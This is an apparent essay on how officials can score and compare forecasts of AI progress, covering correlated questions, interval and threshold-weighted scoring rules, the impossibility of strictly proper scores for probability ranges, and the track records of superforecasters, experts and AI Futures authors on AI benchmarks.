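If an official asks both forecasters about 16 AI milestones for 2027, hoping to have her answer within a year, the outcomes will be closer to one piece of evidence than to 16. Most such milestones depend on how fast AI is speeding up AI research. If research goes faster than expected, many of them will probably arrive together, and if it goes slower, most will probably be late.

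A simple model shows how large the difference can be. In this model, 2027 will be either a fast year, in which each milestone has a 90% chance, or a slow year, in which each has a 10% chance. Within either kind of year, the milestones are independent. Both forecasters accept this model, but one gives a fast year a 68.75% chance and the other gives it 31.25%. They therefore give each milestone 65% and 35% respectively, as before.

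Now suppose 14 of the 16 milestones arrive. An official who treats them as independent would calculate that the outcomes favor the 65% forecaster by about 1,700 to 1. The true ratio is only 2.2 to 1. The outcomes show almost beyond doubt that the year was fast, and the 65% forecaster gave a fast year 2.2 times the probability that the other forecaster did. Because the two disagreed only about whether the year would be fast, another thousand milestones from the same year could not raise the ratio above 2.2.

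The official can avoid this mistake by letting forecasters revise their figures after every outcome and scoring the revised figures. The logarithmic scores then add up correctly even if the questions are related. In the model, after one milestone has arrived, the forecasters would give the next one probabilities of 86% and 74%. A second arrival would favour the bolder forecaster by only another 1.16 to 1. Their forecasts would keep converging after that, so the official would learn almost nothing from further questions about which forecaster to trust.

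Real AI questions are less closely linked than this. A question about a new law or the price of electricity may depend little on the pace of research, and questions from different years have less in common than questions from the same year. But the number of questions in an AI forecaster's record is still a poor guide to how much evidence it provides about their performance.

### Scoring quantities and dates

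Many useful forecasts concern a quantity, such as the length of the longest coding task a new AI system can reliably complete. Forecasters often give an interval for it, which can be graded with the interval score. The score is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside, so lower scores are better. In Gneiting and Raftery's formula, the penalty is 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, where α is the probability left outside the interval. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the penalty is ten times that distance.

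Suppose one forecaster says 2-5 hours, another says 1-9 hours, and the outcome is 6 hours. The narrow interval is 3 hours wide and misses by 1 hour, so its score is 3 + 10 × 1, or 13. The wide interval contains the outcome, so its score is just its width, 8, which is better because lower scores are better. If the outcome had been 4 hours, the narrow interval would have had the better score, 3 compared with 8.

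The factor of ten makes the rule proper. If a forecaster raises the top of her interval by a minute, she adds one minute to her score whatever the outcome, but removes ten minutes if the outcome lies above the interval. The change lowers her expected score as long as she thinks the chance of that is more than 10%, so she does best to set the top where she sees a 10% chance of a higher outcome. The same reasoning puts the bottom where she sees a 10% chance of a lower one. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues, 2020) proves that no scoring rule can reliably elicit the shortest 80% interval instead.

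Among methods whose intervals contain the outcome equally often, the one with the narrowest intervals is not always the best. Gneiting and Raftery show this with a simulated series whose next value is sometimes easy to predict and sometimes hard. They made 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods for 95% intervals, and each method's intervals contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals had an average width of 3.79, against 4.00 for the next. It achieved this by shrinking its interval to a single point when uncertainty was greatest, and its average interval score was worse, 10.64 against 9.55.

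The continuous ranked probability score evaluates a forecaster's whole distribution. For every value y, let F(y) be her stated chance that the outcome will be y or less. Each F(y) is a probability forecast with its own Brier score, and the continuous ranked probability score is the integral of those Brier scores over all values of y.

If a forecaster gives equal chances to 2, 5 and 8 hours and the outcome is 6 hours, her score is the sum of her squared errors over three ranges. For any threshold between 2 and 5 hours, she gave a one in three chance that the outcome would fall below it. It did not, which adds 3 × (1/3)². Between 5 and 6 hours, she gave a two in three chance to the same false claim, which adds 1 × (2/3)². Between 6 and 8 hours, the claim was true and her two in three chance was one third too low, which adds 2 × (1/3)². The total is 1 hour. A single-value forecast is scored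 by the size of its error, so a prediction of 5 hours would also have scored 1 hour.

This approach also lets officials start scoring date forecasts before the event arrives. The earlier forecaster, who thought 2027 was the most likely year, gave a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, 45% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2029. Suppose a sceptic gives 5%, 10% and 15%. If the event has not arrived by the end of 2028, the sceptic has a much better total Brier score, 0.0125 against 0.2925. If it then arrives in 2029, the forecaster has the better total, 0.495 against 0.735. A government can also give more weight to the deadlines that matter for its plans. But all three deadlines concern a single arrival, so they are another case of related questions.

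### Scores as averages over decisions

The main argument for the Brier score so far has been that it rewards honest forecasts, but the logarithmic score and infinitely many others do too. A theorem by Schervish shows how these scores differ by relating them to decisions.

Levinstein gives the example of Alice, who must decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking one makes her 2 units worse off if it stays dry, and going without makes her 3 units worse off if it rains. She should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40%. This is her action threshold, the probability above which she can expect to be better off acting than not acting. Forecasts of 45% and 95% are equally useful for her decision because both are above 40%.

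Other people have other thresholds. To put them all on one scale, we can assign someone with threshold t a loss of t for acting needlessly and 1−t for failing to act when the event happens. For Alice, those losses are 0.4 and 0.6. If people with every threshold from 0 to 1 rely on the same forecast, q, and the event happens, everyone with a threshold above q has wrongly failed to act. Adding up 1−t from q to 1 gives a total loss of (1−q)²/2. If the event does not happen, everyone with a threshold below q has acted needlessly, and adding up t from 0 to q gives q²/2. Each total is half the forecast's Brier score for that outcome.

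The Brier score therefore measures how much people lose by relying on a forecast, if all thresholds matter equally. Schervish proved that, with some technical exceptions, every proper score is an average of this kind with different weights. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to work by Shuford and others in 1966. The logarithmic score gives a threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1−t)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

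Neither set of weights suits everyone. Levinstein gives the example of the chance that his house will burn down in the next year. Whether that chance is 1% or 0.01% matters a great deal to him, because it affects how much insurance he should buy, but equal weights would give the difference very little importance. Logarithmic weights would give too much importance to the difference between one in a million and one in ten million, which doesn't matter to him in practice.

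This means that the forecaster with the best Brier score may not give the best policy advice. Suppose a government can take a precaution against each of 60 possible incidents. Each precaution costs £5 million and prevents £100 million of damage if the incident would otherwise happen, so it is worth taking when the chance of the incident is above 5%. Forty of the incidents look unlikely, but four of them happen. Forecaster A gives each of the 40 a 3% chance, and forecaster B gives each a 10% chance. Of the other 20, A gives ten a 90% chance, and nine of those happen. A gives the remaining ten a 10% chance, and one of those happens. B cannot tell these 20 apart and gives each a 50% chance.

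| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score | Precautions | Damage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.093 | 0.36 | £100 million | £400 million | £500 million |
| B | 0.143 | 0.45 | £300 million | none | £300 million |

A wins easily on both scores because she was much better at the 20 likelier incidents. But the government would have taken precautions against all of those anyway. A's only mistake that mattered was saying 3% instead of 10%, which cost £200 million. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) gives a general formula for such mistakes. If a forecast leads to the wrong action, the expected extra cost is the distance between the true probability and the threshold. Here the distance is 10% minus 5%, so the extra cost is 5% of £100 million, or £5 million, for each of 40 incidents.

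### Weighting the thresholds that matter

A government that knows roughly where its threshold lies can give more weight to thresholds in that range. Suppose it gives equal weight to thresholds from 2% to 8% and none to the rest. B then scores 0.038 and A scores 0.063, so the ranking matches what the government paid. The ordinary Brier score gives those thresholds only 6% of the total weight.

This version is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 50% could report 99% without changing her score, since both are above every threshold that has weight. Schervish's theorem suggests fixing this by giving every threshold some weight. For example, weights proportional to t(1−t)¹⁹, where t is the threshold, peak at 5% and fall on both sides but stay above zero everywhere between 0% and 100%. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses weights from the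 same family, with a peak at 25%, to score AI agents' forecasts of whether they will complete a task.

If officials cannot agree on a threshold, they can plot each forecaster's average loss at every threshold, a graph that statisticians call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, her forecasts are better for every decision. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's solar flare forecasts beat the Korean agency's at every threshold. If the curves cross, as A's and B's would, the choice depends on the threshold. Officials should therefore decide how much weight to give each threshold before the outcomes are known, or each side will be tempted to pick the thresholds at which its favourite did best.

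A score that concentrates on a few thresholds ignores many disagreements. At a threshold of 5%, forecasters who give TED-AI a 35% and a 65% chance recommend the same action and get the same score, whatever happens. For an official with that threshold, the disagreement worth scoring is with a forecaster who says 2%, because that forecaster recommends the opposite action.

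## Scoring a range of probabilities

AI Futures gave a 35% to 65% chance that a TED-AI would arrive by the end of 2027. Admirers of the forecast could cite the 65% if one arrives in time and the 35% if none does. Judging the range by whichever end did better would mean that no outcome could count against it. A fair score has to prevent this without discouraging forecasters from admitting that they are unsure.

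### Why the obvious scores fail

The admirers' method becomes a formal rule if we give a range the Brier score of the probability in it that turns out to be most accurate. The range 35-65% then scores 0.1225 whether or not the event happens, while a plain 50% scores 0.25. But 0-100% always scores a perfect 0, so a forecaster who wants the best score should always give that range, even though it gives no information about how likely the event is.

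Scoring the range by its worst member has the opposite fault. The range 35-65% scores 0.4225 whatever happens, and a forecaster who holds it would do better by reporting 50%. Any single number inside a range scores at least as well as the range itself, so forecasters would have no reason to report a range.

A third option is to score the midpoint, but this ignores the width of the range. Someone who settled on 50% after studying the evidence for months and someone who says 0-100% because she has never thought about the question both score 0.25.

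One possible repair to the best-member rule is to add a penalty for width. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) try a penalty equal to the width. A range of 25-75% then scores 1/16 + 1/2, or 9/16, which is worse than the 1/4 scored by a plain 50%. With a smaller penalty of 0.35 times the width, 35-65% scores 0.1225 + 0.105, or 0.2275, which beats both 50% and 0-100%.

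| Scoring rule | 50% | 40-60% | 35-65% | 20-80% | 0-100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best member | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.1225 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Worst member | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.4225 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Midpoint | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best member plus width | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.4225 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Best member plus 0.35 × width | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.2275 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

These scores are the same whether or not the event happens, because every range in the table is centred on 50%. Under the scoring in the last row, a forecaster whose real range is 20-80% would score 0.25 by reporting it and a better 0.2275 by reporting 35-65%, with no risk. Someone whose real range is 40-60% should also report 35-65%. If the charge were 0.2 times the width, every forecaster whose range is centred on 50% should report 20-80%. The official who sets the charge therefore determines the width, and the reports are not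 evidence of what the forecasters believe.

The interval score from the previous section doesn't help either. It works for quantities because the outcome can fall inside the interval, but TED-AI will either arrive (1) or not (0), and both values lie outside 35-65%. Under the version for 80% intervals, the range scores 0.3 + 10 × 0.35, or 3.8. A plain 50% scores 5 and 0-100% scores 1, so the widest range again gets the best (lowest) score.

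### The impossibility theorem

Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no cleverer formula can succeed, in work whose journal version appeared in 2012. Their theorem says that no continuous, real-valued score for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper. It has these conditions:

- The forecaster's belief about an event is an interval of probabilities, and she reports an interval.
- The score is one real number that depends only on her report and on what happens.
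- A tiny change in the report makes only a tiny change in the score.
- If her interval shrinks to a single probability, she chooses her report by its expected score, as usual.
- She never reports an interval if she could report another that scores better whatever happens. If another scores at least as well whatever happens, she has no reason to reject it.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see on a graph where each possible report is a point. The horizontal axis shows the report's score if the event happens, and the vertical axis shows its score if the event does not happen. Lower scores are better. Under the Brier score, the single probabilities from 0 to 100% trace a curve from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Moving along the curve improves one score and worsens the other, so a forecaster has to choose a point based on how likely she thinks the event is.

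A range has two ends that can vary separately, but there are only two outcomes. If two ranges land on the same point of the graph, they get the same scores, so a forecaster who holds one has no reason to report it rather than the other. If every range lands on a different point and the score is continuous, the ranges close to 35-65% must fill a patch of the graph around the point for 35-65%. Part of that patch lies below and to the left of the point, where both scores are better. Some other range therefore scores better than 35-65% whichever outcome occurs, and a forecaster who believes 35-65% would get a worse score by reporting it honestly.

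Slightly relaxing the conditions does not avoid this result. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's *Scoring imprecise credences* extends it to any finite number of events and to scores that can be infinite. The paper also shows that giving up continuity helps only if the score jumps almost everywhere. Two nearly identical ranges could then receive very different scores, which would be hard to justify to either forecaster.

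The theorem is about incentives and doesn't settle whether it is reasonable to hold an imprecise probability. It also applies only to some of the ranges that forecasters publish. If 35-65% is the spread of six authors' figures, an official can ask for all six and score each one. Nor does the theorem apply to a forecaster's interval for a quantity, provided it summarises a single probability distribution that she holds. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) describes how the Delphi group, which ran a US government-funded hub for COVID-19 forecasts, used a weighted interval score to compare models of cases, hospitalisations and deaths. By November 2021 the group was building its combined forecast from the ten models that had scored best over the previous 12 weeks.

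### Does accuracy have to be one number?

The theorem also matters to philosophers because it bears on two views Jim Joyce has defended: that accuracy is what makes degrees of belief rational, and that thin evidence calls for imprecise probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general form of the theorem to argue that he cannot hold both views without giving something up.

They would drop the assumption of "strict immodesty", which holds that, as far as accuracy goes, a rational person must regard her own belief as the only rational one. They find this too demanding. If Jules thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 and Jim thinks it is 0.901, it seems odd that each must consider the other irrational. They suggest that a rational person need only count her own belief among the rational ones.

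This milder requirement is consistent with imprecise probabilities, but it limits how ranges can be scored. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler add a few modest conditions, such as that one range must score better than another if every number in it is closer to the truth. They prove that any measure of accuracy meeting all the conditions gives each range the same score as some single probability within it. The range 35-65%, for example, might get the same score as 50% or 42%. Replacing the midpoint rule with another formula that meets these conditions therefore wouldn't solve its failure to account for width.

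Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb, who also judge beliefs by accuracy, see the impossibility result as another reason to reject imprecise probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler disagree, because the case for imprecise probabilities never rested on accuracy. Someone who has flipped a strange coin many times and judges it fair has much better evidence than someone who has never seen it. The second person might reasonably answer 0-100%, and the width of that range would show how little evidence she has. I find this convincing, and it suggests officials should assess a range by asking what evidence supports it.

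According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, Joyce replied in conversation that a range need not have a single degree of accuracy. One option is to give the range the scores of all its members. A forecast of 35-65% then scores everything from 0.1225 to 0.4225, whether or not a TED-AI arrives in time. A rival forecast of 50% scores 0.25, which is inside that band, so neither forecast is clearly more accurate. A rival forecast of 2% scores 0.9604 if a TED-AI arrives in time and 0.0004 if it does not. It is clearly less accurate than the range in the first case and clearly more accurate in the second.

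They answer that precise beliefs would then have the same problem. Jim might be right to be confident that it rains a lot in Seattle and wrong to be confident that Munich is in northern Germany. Any overall figure for his accuracy depends on how much weight each question gets, which depends on what someone cares about. This is awkward for a theory that treats accuracy as independent of anyone's interests. It should trouble a government much less, since choosing a score already means choosing which decisions matter most.

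### Eliciting the two ends separately

The theorem rules out using a single numerical score to elicit both ends of a range, but Seidenfeld and colleagues show that an official who knows how the forecaster makes decisions can elicit either end alone. Their method works when the forecaster follows a rule called Gamma-maximin, judging each option by its worst expected result over the whole range. It also works if the forecaster first narrows the options with a test called E-admissibility.

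The ordinary Brier score would fail here because it would lead forecasters with different ranges to report the same number. Suppose a forecaster's range is 35-65%. If she reports a single number below 50%, her expected score is worst when the true probability is 65%, and if she reports one above 50%, it is worst when the true probability is 35%. She limits her worst case best by reporting 50%, as would anyone else whose range contains 50%.

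To elicit the lower end, the official adds a penalty of 1 if the event does not happen. The score is then (1−r)² if it happens and 1 + r² if it does not. If the chance of the event is P, the expected score is:

P(1−r)² + (1−P)(1 + r²) = 1 + r² − 2Pr

For any positive r, the expected score is now worst when P is lowest. The forecaster therefore plans for 35%, so her expected score is 1 + r² − 0.7r. Reporting 20% or 50% gives 0.90, while reporting 35% gives 0.8775, the lowest she can get. Adding the penalty when the event does happen leads her to report the upper end in the same way.

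Adding the two scores together would not reward honesty, because the honest range would score 1.545 whatever happens, while reporting 50% for both ends would score a better 1.5. Seidenfeld and colleagues instead rank the scores in order of importance. The forecaster first makes her lower-end score as good as possible, and considers the upper-end score only to choose among reports that tie on the lower-end score.

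Under this method, she does best by reporting her range honestly, but I doubt that it gives officials a useful way to compare forecasters. The upper ends would affect the comparison only when two forecasters' lower-end scores were exactly equal. The method also works only if the forecaster is cautious in exactly the way it assumes. If she has the same range but bases her decisions on its midpoint, she will report 50% for both ends.

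### Letting the official choose the trade-off

Konek accepts the theorem and asks what a single-number score can still do. He judges a range by the bets it commits a forecaster to. A forecaster whose range is 35-65% would buy the £100 ticket from earlier for less than £35 and sell it for more than £65. If a TED-AI arrives in time, she was wrong to be willing to sell at prices between £65 and £100, and she missed a gain by being unwilling to buy at prices between £35 and £100.

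We can add up the losses from bad sales and the missed gains over all those prices, in units of £100. The losses come to 0.35²/2, or 0.061, and the missed gains come to 0.65²/2, or 0.211, for a total of 0.2725. A plain 50% totals 0.25, so the single number does better under equal weights. If we instead multiply the losses by 1.3 and the missed gains by 0.7, the range scores 0.2275 and 50% still scores 0.25. For ranges centred on 50%, this unequal weighting gives exactly the scores in the last row of the table. The penalty for width in that row therefore reflects a judgement about how much worse it is to endorse a bad bet than to miss a good one.

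Konek hopes to show that for every consistent set of beliefs, there is a score of this type under which no rival set does better in every outcome. His construction for events with three possible outcomes, which he admits is complicated, fully achieves this only if two conjectures hold. Even if they do, different ranges will need different scores, so the official still has to choose a score.

Konek argues that a score that pushes people towards wider or narrower ranges can be useful. An expert who is terrified of being wrong may give a range too wide for anyone to act on, and a score that pushes her to narrow it could bring out information she would otherwise withhold. Public health officials might also want a score that pushes an overconfident expert to widen her range. Konek adds that engineers need smooth, single-number scores to train neural networks to produce ranges. But if a score has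 pushed the AI Futures forecasters towards 35-65%, a minister can't treat the width as a measure of how unsure they are.

### Bringing in the person who will use the forecast

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, trace the difficulty to the forecaster's indecision. Because she believes a range of probabilities, she can't say which report has the best expected score. They prove that only a score that ignores the report can make an honest report look at least as good as any other at every probability in her range. In their solution, the official tells the forecaster the rule for turning a range into a decision, then gives her a share of the results.

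If the official says she will always act on the midpoint, honesty costs the forecaster nothing, but neither does reporting 50% instead of 35-65%, because both lead to the same action. Singh and colleagues get round this by making the official choose her method at random. Suppose her losses equal the Brier score of whatever probability she acts on. The procedure could then go as follows:

1. The official announces that she will draw a fraction between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and act on the probability that far along the reported range.
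2. The forecaster, whose belief is 35-65%, reports a range.
3. The official draws one third. If the report was 35-65%, she acts on 45%.
4. When the outcome is known, the forecaster bears a share of the official's loss.

The forecaster applies the same fraction to her own range and treats the result as her probability. She therefore wants the official to act on 45% if the draw is one third and on 55% if it is two thirds. Only reporting her true range leads the official to act on the probability she wants for every draw. If she reported 50%, her expected score would be worse by 0.05² for either of these draws, and by 0.0075 on average over all draws.

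That last step makes the strong assumption that the forecaster will adopt the official's fraction, whatever it turns out to be, when she judges her own prospects. If she just wants the best record, she does better to report 50% than an honest 35-65%. Averaged over the draws, the range scores 0.2575 whether or not the event happens, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get for 50%. A result of this kind follows from the impossibility theorem, because the average over the draws is a continuous, single-number score.

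The method also needs an official whose best action differs for every probability. A government setting the size of a budget may come close to this, but one deciding whether to impose a pause would make the same choice given 35-65% or 45-50% if both ranges lie above its action threshold.

### What forecasters lose by being vague

There is good evidence that forecasters lose information if they replace ranges, which are hard to score, with a few broad categories. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took the odds to be favourable.

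The study uses 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited participants for forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency began sponsoring in 2011. Participants gave numerical probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a given date. Friedman and colleagues then grouped these forecasts into broader categories to match the ways analysts usually express uncertainty. Phrases such as "we judge" amount to two categories, levels of confidence to three, and official lists of probability words to seven, compared with 101 for whole percentages.

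The coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate, even though rounding can help overconfident forecasters by pulling their extreme figures towards the middle. The result held for different scoring rules, time horizons and types of question, and did not depend on extreme forecasts. A broad range of participants, not just the most numerate or educated, could make useful distinctions finer than the categories allowed.

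Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Her average Brier score is 0.167. Replacing each probability with the midpoint of its category worsens that score by about 1% with seven equal categories, 5.6% with three and 12.5% with two. Real losses depend on which probabilities forecasters use and how good their forecasts are.

It is less clear how far the finding applies to AI. The tournament questions resemble questions about TED-AI in that they were not chosen to suit statistical models. But they had clear answers by the end of the tournament, so the researchers could check whether events given a 70% probability happened more often than events given 60%. Nobody can yet do that for forecasts of a technology several steps beyond anything that exists. There is also less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because many people answered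 the same questions.

I would take the study as a reason to record exact probabilities for AI milestones and check later how much of that precision was justified. An official can round 62% to "likely" later, but she can't recover 62% from "likely" or from 35-65%.

### What to ask the forecaster

The official can avoid most of these problems by asking for one probability to score and keeping the range as separate information. She should say which number she will score before the outcome is known. Suppose an AI Futures author gives 47% (an assumed figure) for TED-AI arriving before 2028 without a slowdown. His Brier score will be 0.2809 if it arrives by then and 0.2209 if it does not, and neither he nor his critics can later choose a more convenient number.

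She should then ask for his range and where it comes from. He might say that 35% and 65% are his colleagues' lowest and highest figures, or that he can't justify anything narrower from the evidence. She should record his answer without adding points for a narrow or wide range, since points would give him a reason to report a different range.

Some forecasters will refuse to give a single number because they think the evidence does not support one. The scorer can then record the scores of both ends of their range, as in the reply to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler above, and rank them only against rivals whose scores do not fall between those two.

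Last, she asks what would narrow the range. Suppose the author says that METR will measure AI's effect on research speed again in the spring. He sees a 40% chance that the estimate will rise, which would raise his probability to 65%, and a 60% chance that it won't, which would lower his probability to 35%. His current probability should then be 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 35%, or 47%, which matches the figure he gave. If he had said 55%, he would have to change at least one of his numbers.

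The official can score the forecaster's 40% in the spring, long before anyone knows the outcome for TED-AI. She can also check whether he moves to 65% or 35% as he said he would. If he still says 47% after the new estimate comes out, she should ask him what purpose the range served.

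## Checking the forecasters' record on AI

Nobody can score the TED-AI forecasts of the AI Futures authors or their critics until the end of 2027. An official who must decide sooner how far to trust them can only look at earlier AI forecasts whose outcomes are known. Most of these underestimated how well AI would do on tests. The AI Futures authors are a partial exception, because their best-known scenario has mostly predicted faster progress than has occurred.

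### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough scoring so far covers the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear war, and rewarded them for accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on four AI tests.

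| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress on all four tests. If we read each figure as the chance of progress at least this fast, and treat the tests as independent, the superforecasters gave the four results together a chance of about 1 in 32,000 and the experts about 1 in 500, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the tests are not independent. They are another case of questions that share a cause, because the same general improvement in language models contributed to all four results. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by only 3.7 to 1.

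The participants underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in two climate technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air. Adjusting every technology forecast toward faster progress would have made the AI forecasts more accurate but the climate forecasts less accurate.

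Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The two rules are hard to beat on such questions but are poor guides to sudden change.

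An earlier project had found the same weakness on AI tests. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores from the company Hypermind. He reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the first year's results fell in the far upper tail of those forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

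Older records are less one-sided. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged their answers "just right" overall. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that the community's average Brier score was 0.146 in a Metaculus AI tournament that ran from December 2018 to December 2019, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Many of the tournament's questions were still open when the organisers calculated that average.

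### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely did better on the questions about AI test results in a survey that asked for forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses answers from 421 people, most of them recruited by the newsletter AI Digest. Half of the 421 expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

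| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is an expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
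| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, expected far more public concern than there was, and underestimated revenue by almost half. Their FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact. So was the 42.4% forecast from 22 forecasters on Metaculus' question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*.

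The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of several risks. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the medians have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Three questions are too few to say much about skill. Respondents explained that their figure for weapons was low because they doubted that AI would meaningfully help people without expert training.

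The LEAP panel is larger and more varied. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) records answers given in August and September 2025 by 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In a later wave, from 20 November to 20 December, panellists predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

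The apparent five-year error was measured on a test with only 15 hard problems, as a reader of the Institute's post pointed out. The median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had together solved three, but no more than one each. The experts still underestimated the pace of progress, but the gap was about three problems, which is smaller than it looks in percentages.

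The most recent comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | What had happened |
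|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
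| Work tasks done with AI assistance, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |

METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to its post on updated AI timelines, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's horizons in the survey wave it ran in April and May 2026. If Todd's three-hour figure comes from that wave, the panellists' forecast for December was a level that AI reached at about the time they answered. They may have been wrong as much because they didn't know about recent results as because they misjudged future progress.

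Todd's FrontierMath figure for 2025 agrees with Epoch AI's. His LiveCodeBench figure differs from the Institute's, since 53% would be eight of 15 problems instead of five. The test's problems change over time, so the two figures may come from different sets. Either result would have beaten Todd's forecast a year early.

His choice of questions matters more. Most of his comparison concerns benchmarks, and AI has nearly reached the maximum score on the most striking one. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening near the top. Suppose a score rises from 10% to 90% in a year, passing 50% halfway. A forecaster who gets the shape right but expects everything six months late will be 40 points too low for half the year. An error of 40 points can therefore mean a delay of only six months, which would matter much less in a forecast about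 TED-AI. The FrontierMath forecast was off by more than six months, because Todd had expected a score of 97% only in 2030.

Comparing forecasts before their deadlines also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. Suppose a panel makes 20 forecasts for the end of 2026, and ten turn out too high and ten too low. By October, AI may already have passed six of the forecasts that were too low, but nobody can yet prove that any were too high. A reviewer would count six underestimates and no overestimates. Todd himself predicted revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. He now thinks this may be too high, but nobody can score it until the year ends.

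### The mathematics surprise

The largest apparent error concerns mathematics. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an important unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

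If the proof is correct, AI reached the milestone about 28 years before the median date. But mathematicians may need several years to confirm it, so the forecast has not yet failed. A single early result also would not show that the researchers were badly calibrated. Someone with a median of 2054 could have given a 5% chance of a solution by 2027, and events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. Todd gave 7% for December 2027.

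LEAP's experts were considerably more optimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The two surveys cannot be compared directly, because LEAP's question also counts substantial help, which is easier to achieve than a solution by AI alone.

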